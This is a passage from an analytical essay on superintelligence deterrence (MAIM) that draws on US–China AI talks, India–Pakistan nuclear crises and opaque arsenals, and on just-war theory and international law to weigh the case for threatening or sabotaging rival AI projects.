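China has consistently rejected three-way talks on nuclear reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and did not mention arms reduction talks. New START had expired in February, and *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) notes that no successor treaty includes China. A state that is behind has little reason to accept limits that might keep it there, and China could make the same argument about AI.

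The two governments have started with something easier, a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced both on 25 September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, and called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks are not limited to AI that surpasses humans. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both sides planned the next exchange for November.

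Neither announcement explained what would count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US–China relations would allow. He thought China was near enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which made any cooperation harder.

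The channel might help the United States tell an AI accident from Chinese sabotage. If a runaway AI system crippled an American laboratory, China could use the channel to deny responsibility and offer evidence. The United States would have more reason to believe the denial if China had reported its own accidents honestly before. The channel would help much less with deliberate sabotage, since a state that had hidden its role would be unlikely to admit it when asked. It also doesn't set any of the red lines that MAIM needs.

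In a November speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods could eventually help governments recognise a dangerous project, but each would still have to let the other see its results.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed at the Shenzhen summit that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this did not appear in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or who would check compliance. If both sides kept to this understanding, it would reduce the danger of a machine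 launching missiles in response to an ambiguous attack, but it places no limits on building superintelligence.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Washington is talking to Beijing about AI accidents while trying to preserve the inequality that gives China the most reason to fear American AI.

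## What do South Asia and the undeclared nuclear arsenals show?

India and Pakistan are also unequal nuclear rivals, but unlike the United States and China, they have fought each other several times since both became able to build a bomb. Until 1998, neither openly claimed to have nuclear weapons. Israel still does not, and for years nobody outside North Korea could be sure what weapons it had. Strategists call a nuclear arsenal opaque when other governments suspect or know of it but its owner does not declare or display it. These arsenals matter for AI deterrence because governments will often have to decide how to respond to rival AI projects they can only partly see.

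### Pakistan's threat to go first

India has about six times Pakistan's population and larger, better-funded armed forces. Pakistan would probably lose a long conventional war, so it threatens to use nuclear weapons first.

In *Posturing for Peace*, Narang (2010) distinguishes three nuclear postures, or ways of organising a nuclear force and threatening to use it. A country with a catalytic posture hopes that its weapons will prompt an outside power to step in. India, like China, relies on assured retaliation. Under asymmetric escalation, a country threatens to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons. Pakistan moved from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998 while India's posture stayed the same, and Narang uses this change to isolate the effect of Pakistan's posture. The comparison is imperfect because both countries also tested nuclear weapons that year, ending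 any doubt that they had them.

In his policy brief *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture*, Narang says he thinks the new posture deterred India. He says Indian leaders considered large conventional strikes in 1999, when Pakistani forces seized ground near Kargil in Indian-held Kashmir, in 2002, and in 2008, after terrorists based in Pakistan attacked Mumbai. Each time they held back, partly because they feared nuclear escalation. But he argues that this protection let militants attack Indian cities almost with impunity.

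Pakistan makes its nuclear threat more credible by loosening control of its weapons. If India invaded, Pakistani officers might have to fire before their leaders could send an order, so the army gives them the weapons and perhaps some of the authority to use them. This makes theft and unauthorised use more likely. A state that threatened to sabotage an intelligence recursion might also have to choose between credibility and control. If the recursion took only days, the state's leaders might let cyber commanders act without approval, and one of them could attack a harmless project.

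### India's search for a way to disarm Pakistan

In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), Clary and Narang ask what India could do if Pakistan used a small nuclear weapon against Indian troops on Pakistani soil. India's official doctrine calls for massive retaliation, which outsiders usually take to mean destroying Pakistani cities. Many people doubt that an Indian prime minister would kill millions of civilians in reply to an attack on soldiers. A proportional reply would be easier to believe, but Pakistan could then destroy Indian cities with its surviving long-range weapons. India's remaining option is to destroy those weapons, which number perhaps several dozen.

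India's reasoning is similar to MAIM's because both replace a threat that is hard to believe with an attack that would be useful in itself.

Clary and Narang base their case partly on statements by Indian officials. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, wrote in 2016 that there was a "potential gray area" about when India might strike first, despite its promise not to. He also wrote that Pakistani use of tactical nuclear weapons would free India to carry out a "comprehensive first strike". Clary and Narang also cite what India has bought and built, including more accurate missiles, surveillance drones and Russian S-400 air defences. Former officers told them that crews keep some Indian weapons ready to launch within minutes.

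A reply from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls this evidence circumstantial, though it agrees that a real shift to counterforce and first use could be dangerous. Clary and Narang consider whether Indian scientists are simply building what they can, or whether officials are bluffing to make Pakistan overspend, but find both explanations less likely than a deliberate search for options.

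Even a first strike that destroyed 90 percent of Pakistan's long-range weapons would leave India at risk, because about five missiles might survive. India's defence research agency claims that its interceptors have a 99.8 percent chance of success, which would give India a 99 percent chance of stopping all five. Clary and Narang do not believe the claim. If the chance of stopping each missile were 80 percent, India would stop all five only about a third of the time.

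Pakistan can also make the strike harder. It has tested a missile with several warheads and a nuclear-capable cruise missile for submarines. In a crisis it could spread its aircraft among dozens of runways, and Clary and Narang estimate that India might then need nearly 100 warheads to be confident of destroying the aircraft alone. Decoy launchers are cheap, since a real one is little more than a modified lorry. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircrews flew nearly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers and thought they had destroyed about 80, but they had probably destroyed none.

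Clary and Narang conclude that Pakistan can probably adapt faster than India can get better at disarming it. But some of the adaptations are dangerous. Missiles with several warheads are tempting targets, and terrorists could more easily steal a weapon that soldiers keep moving around the country.

The owner of an AI programme would have fewer cheap ways to adapt. A dummy lorry can pass for a missile launcher, but a convincing dummy data centre would have to draw power and give off heat. A government that could not hide its data centres might therefore try to hide what its chips were doing.

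### The fighting of May 2025

India's restraint ended in 2016, when it sent soldiers across the line dividing Kashmir. In February 2019 it bombed what it called a militant camp at Balakot, in Pakistan proper. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review 127* (2019), a review of Clary and Narang's article, recounts that Pakistan launched its own air strikes the next day, shot down an Indian aircraft and captured the pilot.

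On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it said militants were using. Pakistan said the strikes had killed civilians. Dozens of people died in the four days of air combat, drone attacks and missile strikes that followed. Pakistan claimed to have shot down at least five Indian aircraft. India admitted losing some but did not say how many. It later claimed to have shot down several Pakistani aircraft, which Pakistan denied.

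The most alarming strikes came on 10 May, when India hit several Pakistani air bases. One was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which houses transport and refuelling aircraft. India therefore had an ordinary military reason to attack it, but the base is also close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India's air force denied rumours that it had also hit Kirana Hills, near another of the bases. Outside analysts suspect that Pakistan has stored nuclear weapons in the hills. The IAEA said there had been no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility, though that does not rule out a strike nearby.

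Pakistan's military said that day that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that one was planned. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood finds this kind of ambiguity typical. He writes that India and Pakistan often rely on "rhetorical noise" to make the danger seem greater, without raising the alert level of their weapons. Sood is a former Indian diplomat, and Pakistani writers might describe the signals differently.

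The crisis between India and Pakistan shows that one nuclear power can launch missiles at another's air bases, even near its nuclear headquarters, without starting a nuclear war. So China or the United States might also be willing to risk a limited strike on a data centre. But the United States and China lack the experience of repeated fighting that gives India and Pakistan some idea of what to expect from each other.

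India and Pakistan also had outside help in ending their crises. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb 2026) examines five that American mediation helped to end. Yusuf is a former Pakistani national security adviser, and Pakistan has generally welcomed mediation more than India has. In May 2025 Donald Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it, whereas India said the two armies had agreed to it directly. But Sood also thinks the two countries may need an outsider's help to find a face-saving way out of a crisis. In a crisis over American and Chinese AI projects, no outside power would have comparable influence over both sides.

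In 1988, after years in which Pakistan feared an Indian attack on its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, though neither checks the other's list. A similar pact on AI would be the opposite of MAIM and close to Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to pre-empt each other's progress.

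### Existential deterrence

McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser, coined the phrase "existential deterrence" in The New York Review of Books in June 1983. He thought the superpowers deterred each other mainly because their weapons existed and nobody could predict what would happen if either used one, and that the details of doctrine mattered much less. In 1969 he had written that leaders would see a decision as a catastrophic blunder if it brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their cities.

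Narang's research challenges this idea. In *Posture Matters, but Stability Matters More*, a review of Narang's 2014 book on regional nuclear powers, Shaw says the book demolishes the common assumption that having a nuclear weapon is enough to deter. Pakistan, for instance, seems to have deterred India's army much better after planning and advertising first use of nuclear weapons. Bundy's claim is easier to defend if it covers only nuclear attacks and all-out war.

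The political scientist Devin Hagerty tested a version of the idea on a 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, when neither had declared nuclear weapons. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but called it peaceful, and Pakistan had not tested one. An insurgency in Kashmir had brought the two countries close to war. The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in 1993 that Pakistan had secretly put nuclear weapons on alert and that Washington had feared a nuclear exchange. Hagerty found little evidence for this. He agreed that war had been possible but thought both sides held back because each knew the other could build nuclear weapons.

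In *Nuclear Deterrence in South Asia* (winter 1995–96), Hagerty counted two preventive attacks on nuclear facilities, both in Iraq and both by attackers who did not fear nuclear retaliation. No leaders of nuclear states had launched a pre-emptive first strike when they might have faced nuclear retaliation. He also thought opacity could make deterrence more stable, because neither India nor Pakistan knew enough about the other's weapons to be confident of destroying them all.

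Fetter (1996), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the 1990 Indo-Pakistani Crisis*, replied that uncertainty can also make a government bolder. If it cannot see its opponent's weapons, it may underestimate them. During the Cuban missile crisis, American military leaders wrongly believed that no nuclear warheads had reached Cuba and recommended air strikes followed by an invasion. Fetter adds that the American military became much less enthusiastic about preventive war as it learned more about Soviet forces. He also notes that nobody outside a secret programme can point out its mistakes, such as the Soviets' failure to camouflage their missile sites in Cuba properly.

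Fetter also objects that one peaceful crisis proves very little. He compares it with the space shuttle, which flew successfully 24 times before Challenger exploded. His point is easy to check for the five crises that Yusuf and Zeb examine.

| If each crisis had this chance of becoming a nuclear war | Five crises would all end without one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% of the time |
| 5% | 77% of the time |
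| 10% | 59% of the time |
| 20% | 33% of the time |

All five crises could therefore have ended peacefully even if the risk of nuclear war was higher than most people would tolerate. Their peaceful endings do count against the most pessimistic view, because if each crisis had an even chance of becoming a nuclear war, all five would end peacefully only about 3 percent of the time. This calculation treats the crises as independent and equally dangerous, which they were not.

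### Israel and North Korea

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, though outside analysts estimate that it has about 90. It says only that it will not be the first to introduce them into the Middle East.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, although American newspapers had already reported that Washington assumed Israel had nuclear weapons or the parts for them. They fought over land that Israel had captured in 1967 and did not try to conquer Israel itself. Fear of the bomb may help explain this, but the Egyptian army also had a more immediate reason to stop, since advancing far beyond the range of its anti-aircraft missiles would have exposed it to Israel's air force.

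Iraq's missile attacks on Israel in 1991 are an exception to Hagerty's pattern. Iraq fired about 40 missiles, including some towards the Dimona nuclear reactor. But it did not use chemical warheads, and fear of Israeli or American nuclear retaliation is one possible reason. Iran's missile attacks on Israel since 2024 also show that a suspected arsenal does not protect its owner from conventional attack.

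North Korea is a harder case to interpret. In 1994 the CIA thought it might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor complex at Yongbyon, but signed an agreement with North Korea that October instead. North Korea did not test a weapon until 2006, so for at least 12 years other governments were unsure whether it had one that worked. The possible bombs may have made the United States more careful, but North Korea could also hit Seoul with ordinary artillery. In 1994 the Pentagon estimated that a war might cause more than half a million American and South Korean military casualties in its first three months, even without nuclear weapons.

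Other countries had less success with ambiguity. In 2007 Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria, which had no nuclear weapons and did not retaliate. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because it suspected Iraq of having chemical and biological weapons and of trying to build nuclear ones. It found no stockpiles. Saddam Hussein later told an FBI interrogator that he had resisted inspections because he was more worried about Iran learning how weak Iraq was than about how the United States would respond.

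### When suspicion protects and when it provokes

A suspected bomb deters rivals because it might already be able to destroy a city, but a suspected weapons programme gives them a reason to attack before it produces a bomb. Saddam's Iraq was under suspicion but had no bomb to protect it.

In the earlier examples, the nuclear attacker would gain 100 but lose 10,000 if its target had a bomb. The saboteur, by contrast, fears losing 100 from its rival's superintelligence and expects to lose 30 through retaliation, and its sabotage works half the time.

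| Chance that the suspicion is right | Value of attacking the suspected nuclear power | Value of sabotaging the suspected AI project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | −30 |
| 5% | −400 | −28 |
| 50% | −4,900 | −5 |
| 70% | −6,900 | 5 |
| 90% | −8,900 | 15 |

A suspicion of just over 1 percent is enough to protect the nuclear power, and stronger suspicion protects it more. The AI project is safe only while suspicion stays below 60 percent, so secrecy helps its owner only if it persuades rivals that nothing is happening.

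This changes if the AI system might be finished. If the saboteur saw even a 1 percent chance that the rival's system could already cause damage worth 10,000, the saboteur's expected loss would rise by 100, and it should leave the project alone. A hidden superintelligence could then deter sabotage, as Israel's bombs may deter attack. The most dangerous period would come earlier, when the saboteur was fairly sure that the project was serious but unfinished.

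### Arnold's observability problem

The distinctions between serious and harmless projects, and between finished and unfinished ones, are useful only if governments can tell which is which. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they can.

1. Governments can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.
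2. A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to respond.
3. Many companies work on advanced AI, often at several sites. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories have poor security and Chinese ones have close ties to a state that watches its people.
4. Spying can itself cause a crisis, since a state that monitors its rival's progress can also steal its secrets. The rival may respond with more secrecy or with false information.

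Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage a project that was only a national cloud service, or might miss a new method and do nothing until it was too late.

Suppose American analysts start with a 10 percent chance that China is making a bid for superintelligence. They expect a sudden build-up of chips in 90 percent of real bids, but also in 20 percent of innocent cases. Seeing one raises the chance to 33 percent. If they then see an equally strong sign, such as a burst of new power plants, the chance rises to 69 percent, above the 60 percent at which sabotage became worthwhile. About three in ten attacks on this evidence would hit an innocent project. The share may be higher, because the second sign adds little if both have the same cause, such as a national cloud service that needs chips and power.

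Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. This fear seems exaggerated, since attacking first does little to protect a saboteur's own project. His point about errors is stronger, because a government could make them without such a spiral.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself. They also defend ambiguity, pointing out that laws often use terms such as "reasonable" without defining them and still constrain people.

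But the ambiguity Hendrycks and Khoja defend is about what the saboteur would do. It works much like Bundy's uncertainty, because a government that does not know which step will provoke an attack may avoid several. Arnold is concerned with uncertainty about what the racing state is doing, which makes the saboteur's judgment worse. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference to some extent, since they want AI projects to stay visible and warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would invite panic.

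Their remedy is verification, for example by tracking where chips are and having AI systems help inspect data centres. They think early research on such tools is promising. Arnold objects that the AI-assisted tools do not exist yet and may not arrive before the dangerous thresholds are crossed.

Better tools would not remove the political difficulty. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that whatever reassures a rival also reveals secrets, so governments must decide how much doubt they can live with. He recalls the test ban negotiations of early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. An AI agreement could similarly limit large training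 runs, which governments can partly monitor, but not the algorithmic research that Arnold expects them to miss.

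## Is it more defensible to threaten AI facilities than to threaten cities?

A government that acts on imperfect evidence might sabotage a harmless AI project, but this would be far less terrible than destroying a city. Whether threatening data centres is also much easier to justify than threatening cities depends partly on an older dispute about whether a government may threaten something it should never do.

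### Kavka's paradox

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The threat will work if the nation means it, but spies or leaks might expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong because it would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to wipe out humanity.

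Kavka called this predicament a Special Deterrent Situation. Someone is in it if he correctly believes that:

- he probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act
- the intention would very likely prevent the act
- the harm he threatens is very large, but not much larger than the harm he wants to prevent
- if the act happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out his threat.

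Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an attack that would kill 100 million people. A sincere threat to retaliate cuts the chance to 1 percent, but if the attack happened anyway, the retaliation would kill another 100 million. The threat reduces expected deaths from 20 million to 2 million, so there is a strong case for making it. But once the attack has happened, retaliation would kill 100 million people and save nobody. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

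This contradicts what he called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obviously true. If a man plans a murder but his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think him about as bad as a murderer. The same goes for conditional intentions. Someone who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is not innocent just because the neighbour never does.

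Kavka answered that a deterrent intention affects other people's behaviour whether or not anyone acts on it. If it succeeds, there is never an occasion to act on it. Someone can therefore want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out.

Kavka found this troubling. A rational and good person could not simply decide to retaliate, because he would know that he had conclusive reasons not to. He might have to corrupt himself, perhaps through re-education, until he became willing to do it. A nation that was already willing to retaliate might even be wrong to give up that willingness. Kavka admitted that deterrence would rarely require a real intention to retaliate, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working, though strategists often claimed that nuclear deterrence did require one.

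Kavka wanted his argument to be acceptable even to people who think that some acts are always wrong, so he assumed that forming the intention carried at most a small risk of leading to such an act. His defence therefore does not cover a threat that the government would often have to carry out.

### Can it be right to threaten cities?

In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Anthony Kenny divides people who condemn all-out nuclear war but defend nuclear deterrence into two groups. Some think a few uses of the weapons would be legitimate. Others think no use would be, but that a country may still own the weapons to deter an attack. Kenny himself thought it wrong to intend the retaliation.

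Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian, accepted some uses of nuclear weapons. He asked readers to imagine a holiday weekend on which nobody died on the roads because every driver had discovered a baby tied to his front bumper. Ramsey thought this would be no way to treat babies, and that threatening cities was wrong for the same reason. He proposed aiming at military targets instead. A nuclear attack on those would still kill many civilians nearby, and he expected fear of those deaths to be enough to deter the enemy.

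Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), found both the comparison and the proposal unconvincing. He argued that a baby tied to a bumper is a terrified captive, whereas the residents of Moscow and New York lived much as before. He also argued that a strategist who relies on the prospect of civilian deaths to frighten the enemy cannot dismiss those deaths as an unfortunate side effect.

Walzer nevertheless reluctantly accepted deterrence. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* quotes his explanation that "we threaten to do evil in order not to do it". Walzer based this on what he called supreme emergency. Lund's *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (2011) summarises it as the view that a nation fighting a just war may attack civilians indiscriminately if this is genuinely necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. The usual example is Britain's bombing of German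 cities early in the Second World War, when Germany seemed to be winning. Walzer thought nuclear weapons had made the emergency permanent.

Critics object that Walzer condemned utilitarian reasoning and terrorism, and then allowed something very like both. Lund thinks Walzer's exception for supreme emergencies is narrow enough to be consistent with the rest of his theory. In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Bellamy reads a supreme emergency as a tragedy in which every option is seriously wrong. On that reading, a government that threatened cities might have an excuse but would still have done something terrible.

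The American Catholic bishops tried to find a middle position in their 1983 pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*. They rejected any intention to kill innocent people and reported the Reagan administration's assurances that it did not target Soviet civilians as such. But they noted that American planners had identified 60 military targets in Moscow alone, so attacking those targets might be no better for Muscovites than attacking the city. They gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance as a temporary step towards disarmament.

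John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) that the Western deterrent ultimately depended on a threat to destroy cities. They did not think a democracy could be bluffing, because thousands of officers have to be ready to obey an order to carry out the threat. They concluded that the West should give it up, even if this led to Soviet domination.

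The philosopher Steven Lee argued in the 1980s that deterrence was a form of hostage-holding. A kidnapper wrongs his captive even if he never intends to hurt her, because he puts her in danger to control somebody else. On this view, a government's threat is not much easier to defend if the government is bluffing or if the people it threatens can go about their lives. This is probably the most useful account for AI because it focuses on whose safety the threat puts at risk.

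### Would it be rational to retaliate?

Kavka's paradox is about morality, but a similar paradox arises about self-interest, because a country that has already been destroyed may gain nothing by retaliating. David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. David Lewis replied in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that these are separate acts, each needing its own justification, so it may be right to form the intention even though it would be wrong to retaliate.

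Ten years later Gauthier changed his mind. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) uses two farmers to compare a promise with a threat. Suppose one promises to help with his neighbour's harvest next month if the neighbour helps with his now. Even after keeping the promise, he is better off than if he had never made it, because he has already had the neighbour's help. Now suppose he threatens to stop maintaining their shared lane if the neighbour stops. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer without a usable lane, which is worse than if he had made no threat and maintained it alone.

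Gauthier still thought that a general policy of making threats could be rational. A firm that always responds to price cuts may lose money on one occasion but gain overall. This reasoning cannot justify what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on whoever carried it out, because no earlier gains could make up for the loss. A threat of nuclear retaliation would be apocalyptic if carrying it out brought on the destruction of one's own cities.

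Lewis doubted that American deterrence was paradoxical. After a nuclear attack, a president would not know how much of his country was left, or whether destroying the enemy's remaining missiles would save it. Retaliation might therefore be right. Lewis thought it was enough to intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, retaliation was right. Even a careful attack on missiles would be dreadful, and the enemy could not be sure that an angry president would stop there. Lewis rejected retaliation purely for vengeance, partly because most of the Soviet citizens it killed would have been victims of the Soviet government.

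Sabotage avoids the paradox about self-interest more easily than nuclear retaliation does, because it may delay what the saboteur fears. Gauthier counts a statement as a threat only if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. A state that said it would disable its rival's project, and expected to gain by doing so, would therefore be giving a warning rather than making a threat. Saying it would punish the rival by attacking non-AI assets would still be a threat in his sense.

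### The argument for AI facilities

If it would be permissible to destroy a rival's AI facility in certain circumstances, it should also be permissible to intend to do so in those circumstances, and to say so. The Wrongful Intentions Principle does not rule this out, since the intended act is not wrong. The threat also does not require anyone to become willing to kill millions of people. Lewis makes the general point that there is no paradox when it would be right to carry out the threat.

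The UN Charter forbids states from threatening force as well as using it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if a use of force would be illegal, so would a threat to use it. A threat to attack a data centre is therefore no easier to defend in law than the attack itself.

The table applies Kavka's four conditions to three threats.

| Condition | Destroying cities | Spoiling a training run | Bombing a data centre |
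|---|---|---|---|
| The threat is to harm innocent people | Yes | Hardly, if the damage stays in the project | Yes, staff and users |
| It would very likely deter | Perhaps, between nuclear powers | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| The harm is no greater than the harm it prevents | Roughly equal | Probably far smaller | Smaller, unless it leads to a war |
| Carrying it out would be wrong | Almost certainly | Depends on the circumstances | Depends on the circumstances |

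If destroying the facility would be wrong, Kavka's argument does little to justify threatening to destroy it. He could defend a threat to do wrong because the threat was very likely to deter. A threat to end an AI project may deter a determined racer only if the sabotage is nearly certain to succeed, so there is a substantial chance that the saboteur would have to carry out the threat. MAIM's defenders therefore have to show that the sabotage itself would be justified.

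### Has the rival done anything wrong yet?

The most obvious objection is that the saboteur attacks first. Walzer discusses the War of the Spanish Succession as a preventive war, in which England and its allies fought to stop France from becoming too powerful. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel judged that later events showed they had been too suspicious. Walzer thinks cases like this explain why preventive war makes people uneasy, since we can rightly fight only once someone threatens us.

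He allows a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. An intelligence recursion might well meet the conditions on preparation and waiting. Intent is harder to show, because the same system could cure diseases or design missile defences, and its owners may not have decided what to do with it.

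David Luban, a legal philosopher, argued in 2004 that a general right to wage preventive war would make war much more common, because two rivals who feared each other could both claim that right. He made an exception for some aggressive rogue states, but MAIM is a proposal for great powers, where his worry is strongest.

However, Walzer and Luban were mainly writing about wars, and covert sabotage of a training run is much less destructive than war. In the preface to a later edition of his book, Walzer wrote that force short of war needs its own theory, which would be more permissive than the theory of war. On that basis, a state might be justified in sabotaging a training run on evidence that would not justify a missile strike.

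Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Some lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, often citing a standard from an 1837 incident in which British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline*. Under that standard, the need to act must be so urgent that the state has no choice of means and no time to deliberate. A recursion that would take months to produce superintelligence would not meet it, and even a finished system might never be used to attack anyone.

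In the closest precedent, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel described as self-defence. The law on covert cyberattacks is less settled. The *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force because it physically damaged centrifuges. Quietly making a model perform badly might not count as force, though it could still be unlawful interference in another country's affairs.

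### Self-defence or coercion?

Rehman and his colleagues at RAND called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They say the state seeking total dominance is acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are trying to maintain a balance of power. They argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that sabotage can be a proportionate response because a state with complete power might get around mutual assured destruction.

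A threat can be coercive and still be defensible. A country that promises to resist invasion is trying to coerce the invader, and few people object to that. Whether a threat is defensible depends on whether the rival is entitled to do what the threat is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore need to show that building superintelligence wrongs other countries even before anyone uses it against them.

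Their appeal to the balance of power is weak support for this, since the allies in the War of the Spanish Succession could have made the same appeal. Their argument about loss of control is better because it does not depend on the rival's intentions. A government that ran an intelligence recursion would put people in every country at risk without their consent. Lee raised a similar objection to nuclear deterrence.

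But a state can make this complaint only if it is not taking the same risk. If the United States and China were both running recursions, neither could sabotage the other in the name of humanity without stopping its own. Either side could also make the complaint against the other. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether a country's enemies could also invoke Walzer's exception, and the same question arises here. Americans who accept Hendrycks and Khoja's argument should accept that China could be justified in sabotaging an American project, especially since superintelligence may be more likely to appear first in the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to accept this, given their point about Russia's distrust of American promises.

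The charge that the threats are unilateral is harder to answer. Each government would decide for itself whether an attack was justified, often on secret evidence and with a stake in the answer. In the earlier example, about three in ten attacks would hit an innocent project. Agreed red lines and inspections would make the threats less unilateral, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threats to come first.

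### Staff, customers and proportionality

Even a justified attack may strike only certain targets. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which China and Russia have joined and the United States has not, allows attacks on an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. The American armed forces use a similar definition. A data centre used to plan missile strikes would qualify. One that is training an unfinished model might qualify if the attacker had good evidence that its owner meant to use the model for war, because the definition covers an object's intended purpose. Fear that a rival will become too rich would not make its data centres lawful targets.

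A data centre that also serves civilians can still be a lawful target, but the attacker must take precautions to spare civilians and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. The protocol also gives special protection to nuclear power stations, which matters because some AI companies are buying electricity from them.

The staff of AI facilities are nearly all civilians. Walzer thought munitions workers could be attacked in their factories, because they make what soldiers need to fight, but not in their homes. He would not allow attacks on people who produce soldiers' food, because everyone needs food. An engineer who trains a model to design weapons is like a munitions worker, while a technician who keeps a bank's servers running, perhaps in the same building, is more like a farmer. Walzer's view would rule out assassinating AI researchers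 at home, even those who work on weapons.

Weighing harm against benefit is unreliable when the benefit is avoiding a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* uses "catastrophic" for events that would kill at least 100 million people or be comparably bad. If a missile strike would kill 50 workers, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of such an event would save 100 lives in expectation and so outweigh their deaths. By the same arithmetic, a reduction of one percentage point would justify killing half a million people. Nobody can estimate the effect of a strike that precisely, so a frightened government could justify almost anything. The legal test is stricter, because it counts only a "concrete and direct" military advantage. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians matters even more, because it does not depend on such estimates.

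A saboteur does not need anyone to die to stop a superintelligence project, so the workers are not hostages in Lee's sense. But, as in the earlier racing example, the threat is stronger if the attack would also destroy ordinary services. A government that relied on this would be using the rival's patients and bank customers to control the rival government. Walzer's objection to Ramsey would then apply, because the saboteur could not call the harm incidental while depending on it. Threatening non-AI assets such as ports or banks would be even more clearly hostage-holding.

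### A threat that governments are likelier to carry out

The mildness of a sabotage threat is also a moral drawback, because a president who would hesitate to destroy a city may readily order a cyberattack that kills nobody. Suppose a threat to retaliate against cities fails to deter 1 percent of the time, and a threat of sabotage fails 40 percent of the time. If both governments keep their word, the one that threatened sabotage will attack 40 times as often. That frequency matters because some attacks would hit innocent projects, and states might come to see sabotage as normal.

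The greater danger is nuclear war. If each act of sabotage had a 0.3 percent chance of starting a war that killed 200 million people, as in an earlier example, each would cause 600,000 expected deaths, compared with perhaps 50 from a missile hitting an isolated data centre. Almost all the expected deaths would be in cities. The real chance may be much lower for covert sabotage, but it would have to be below about one in four million for the expected deaths from war to be fewer than the deaths at the data centre.

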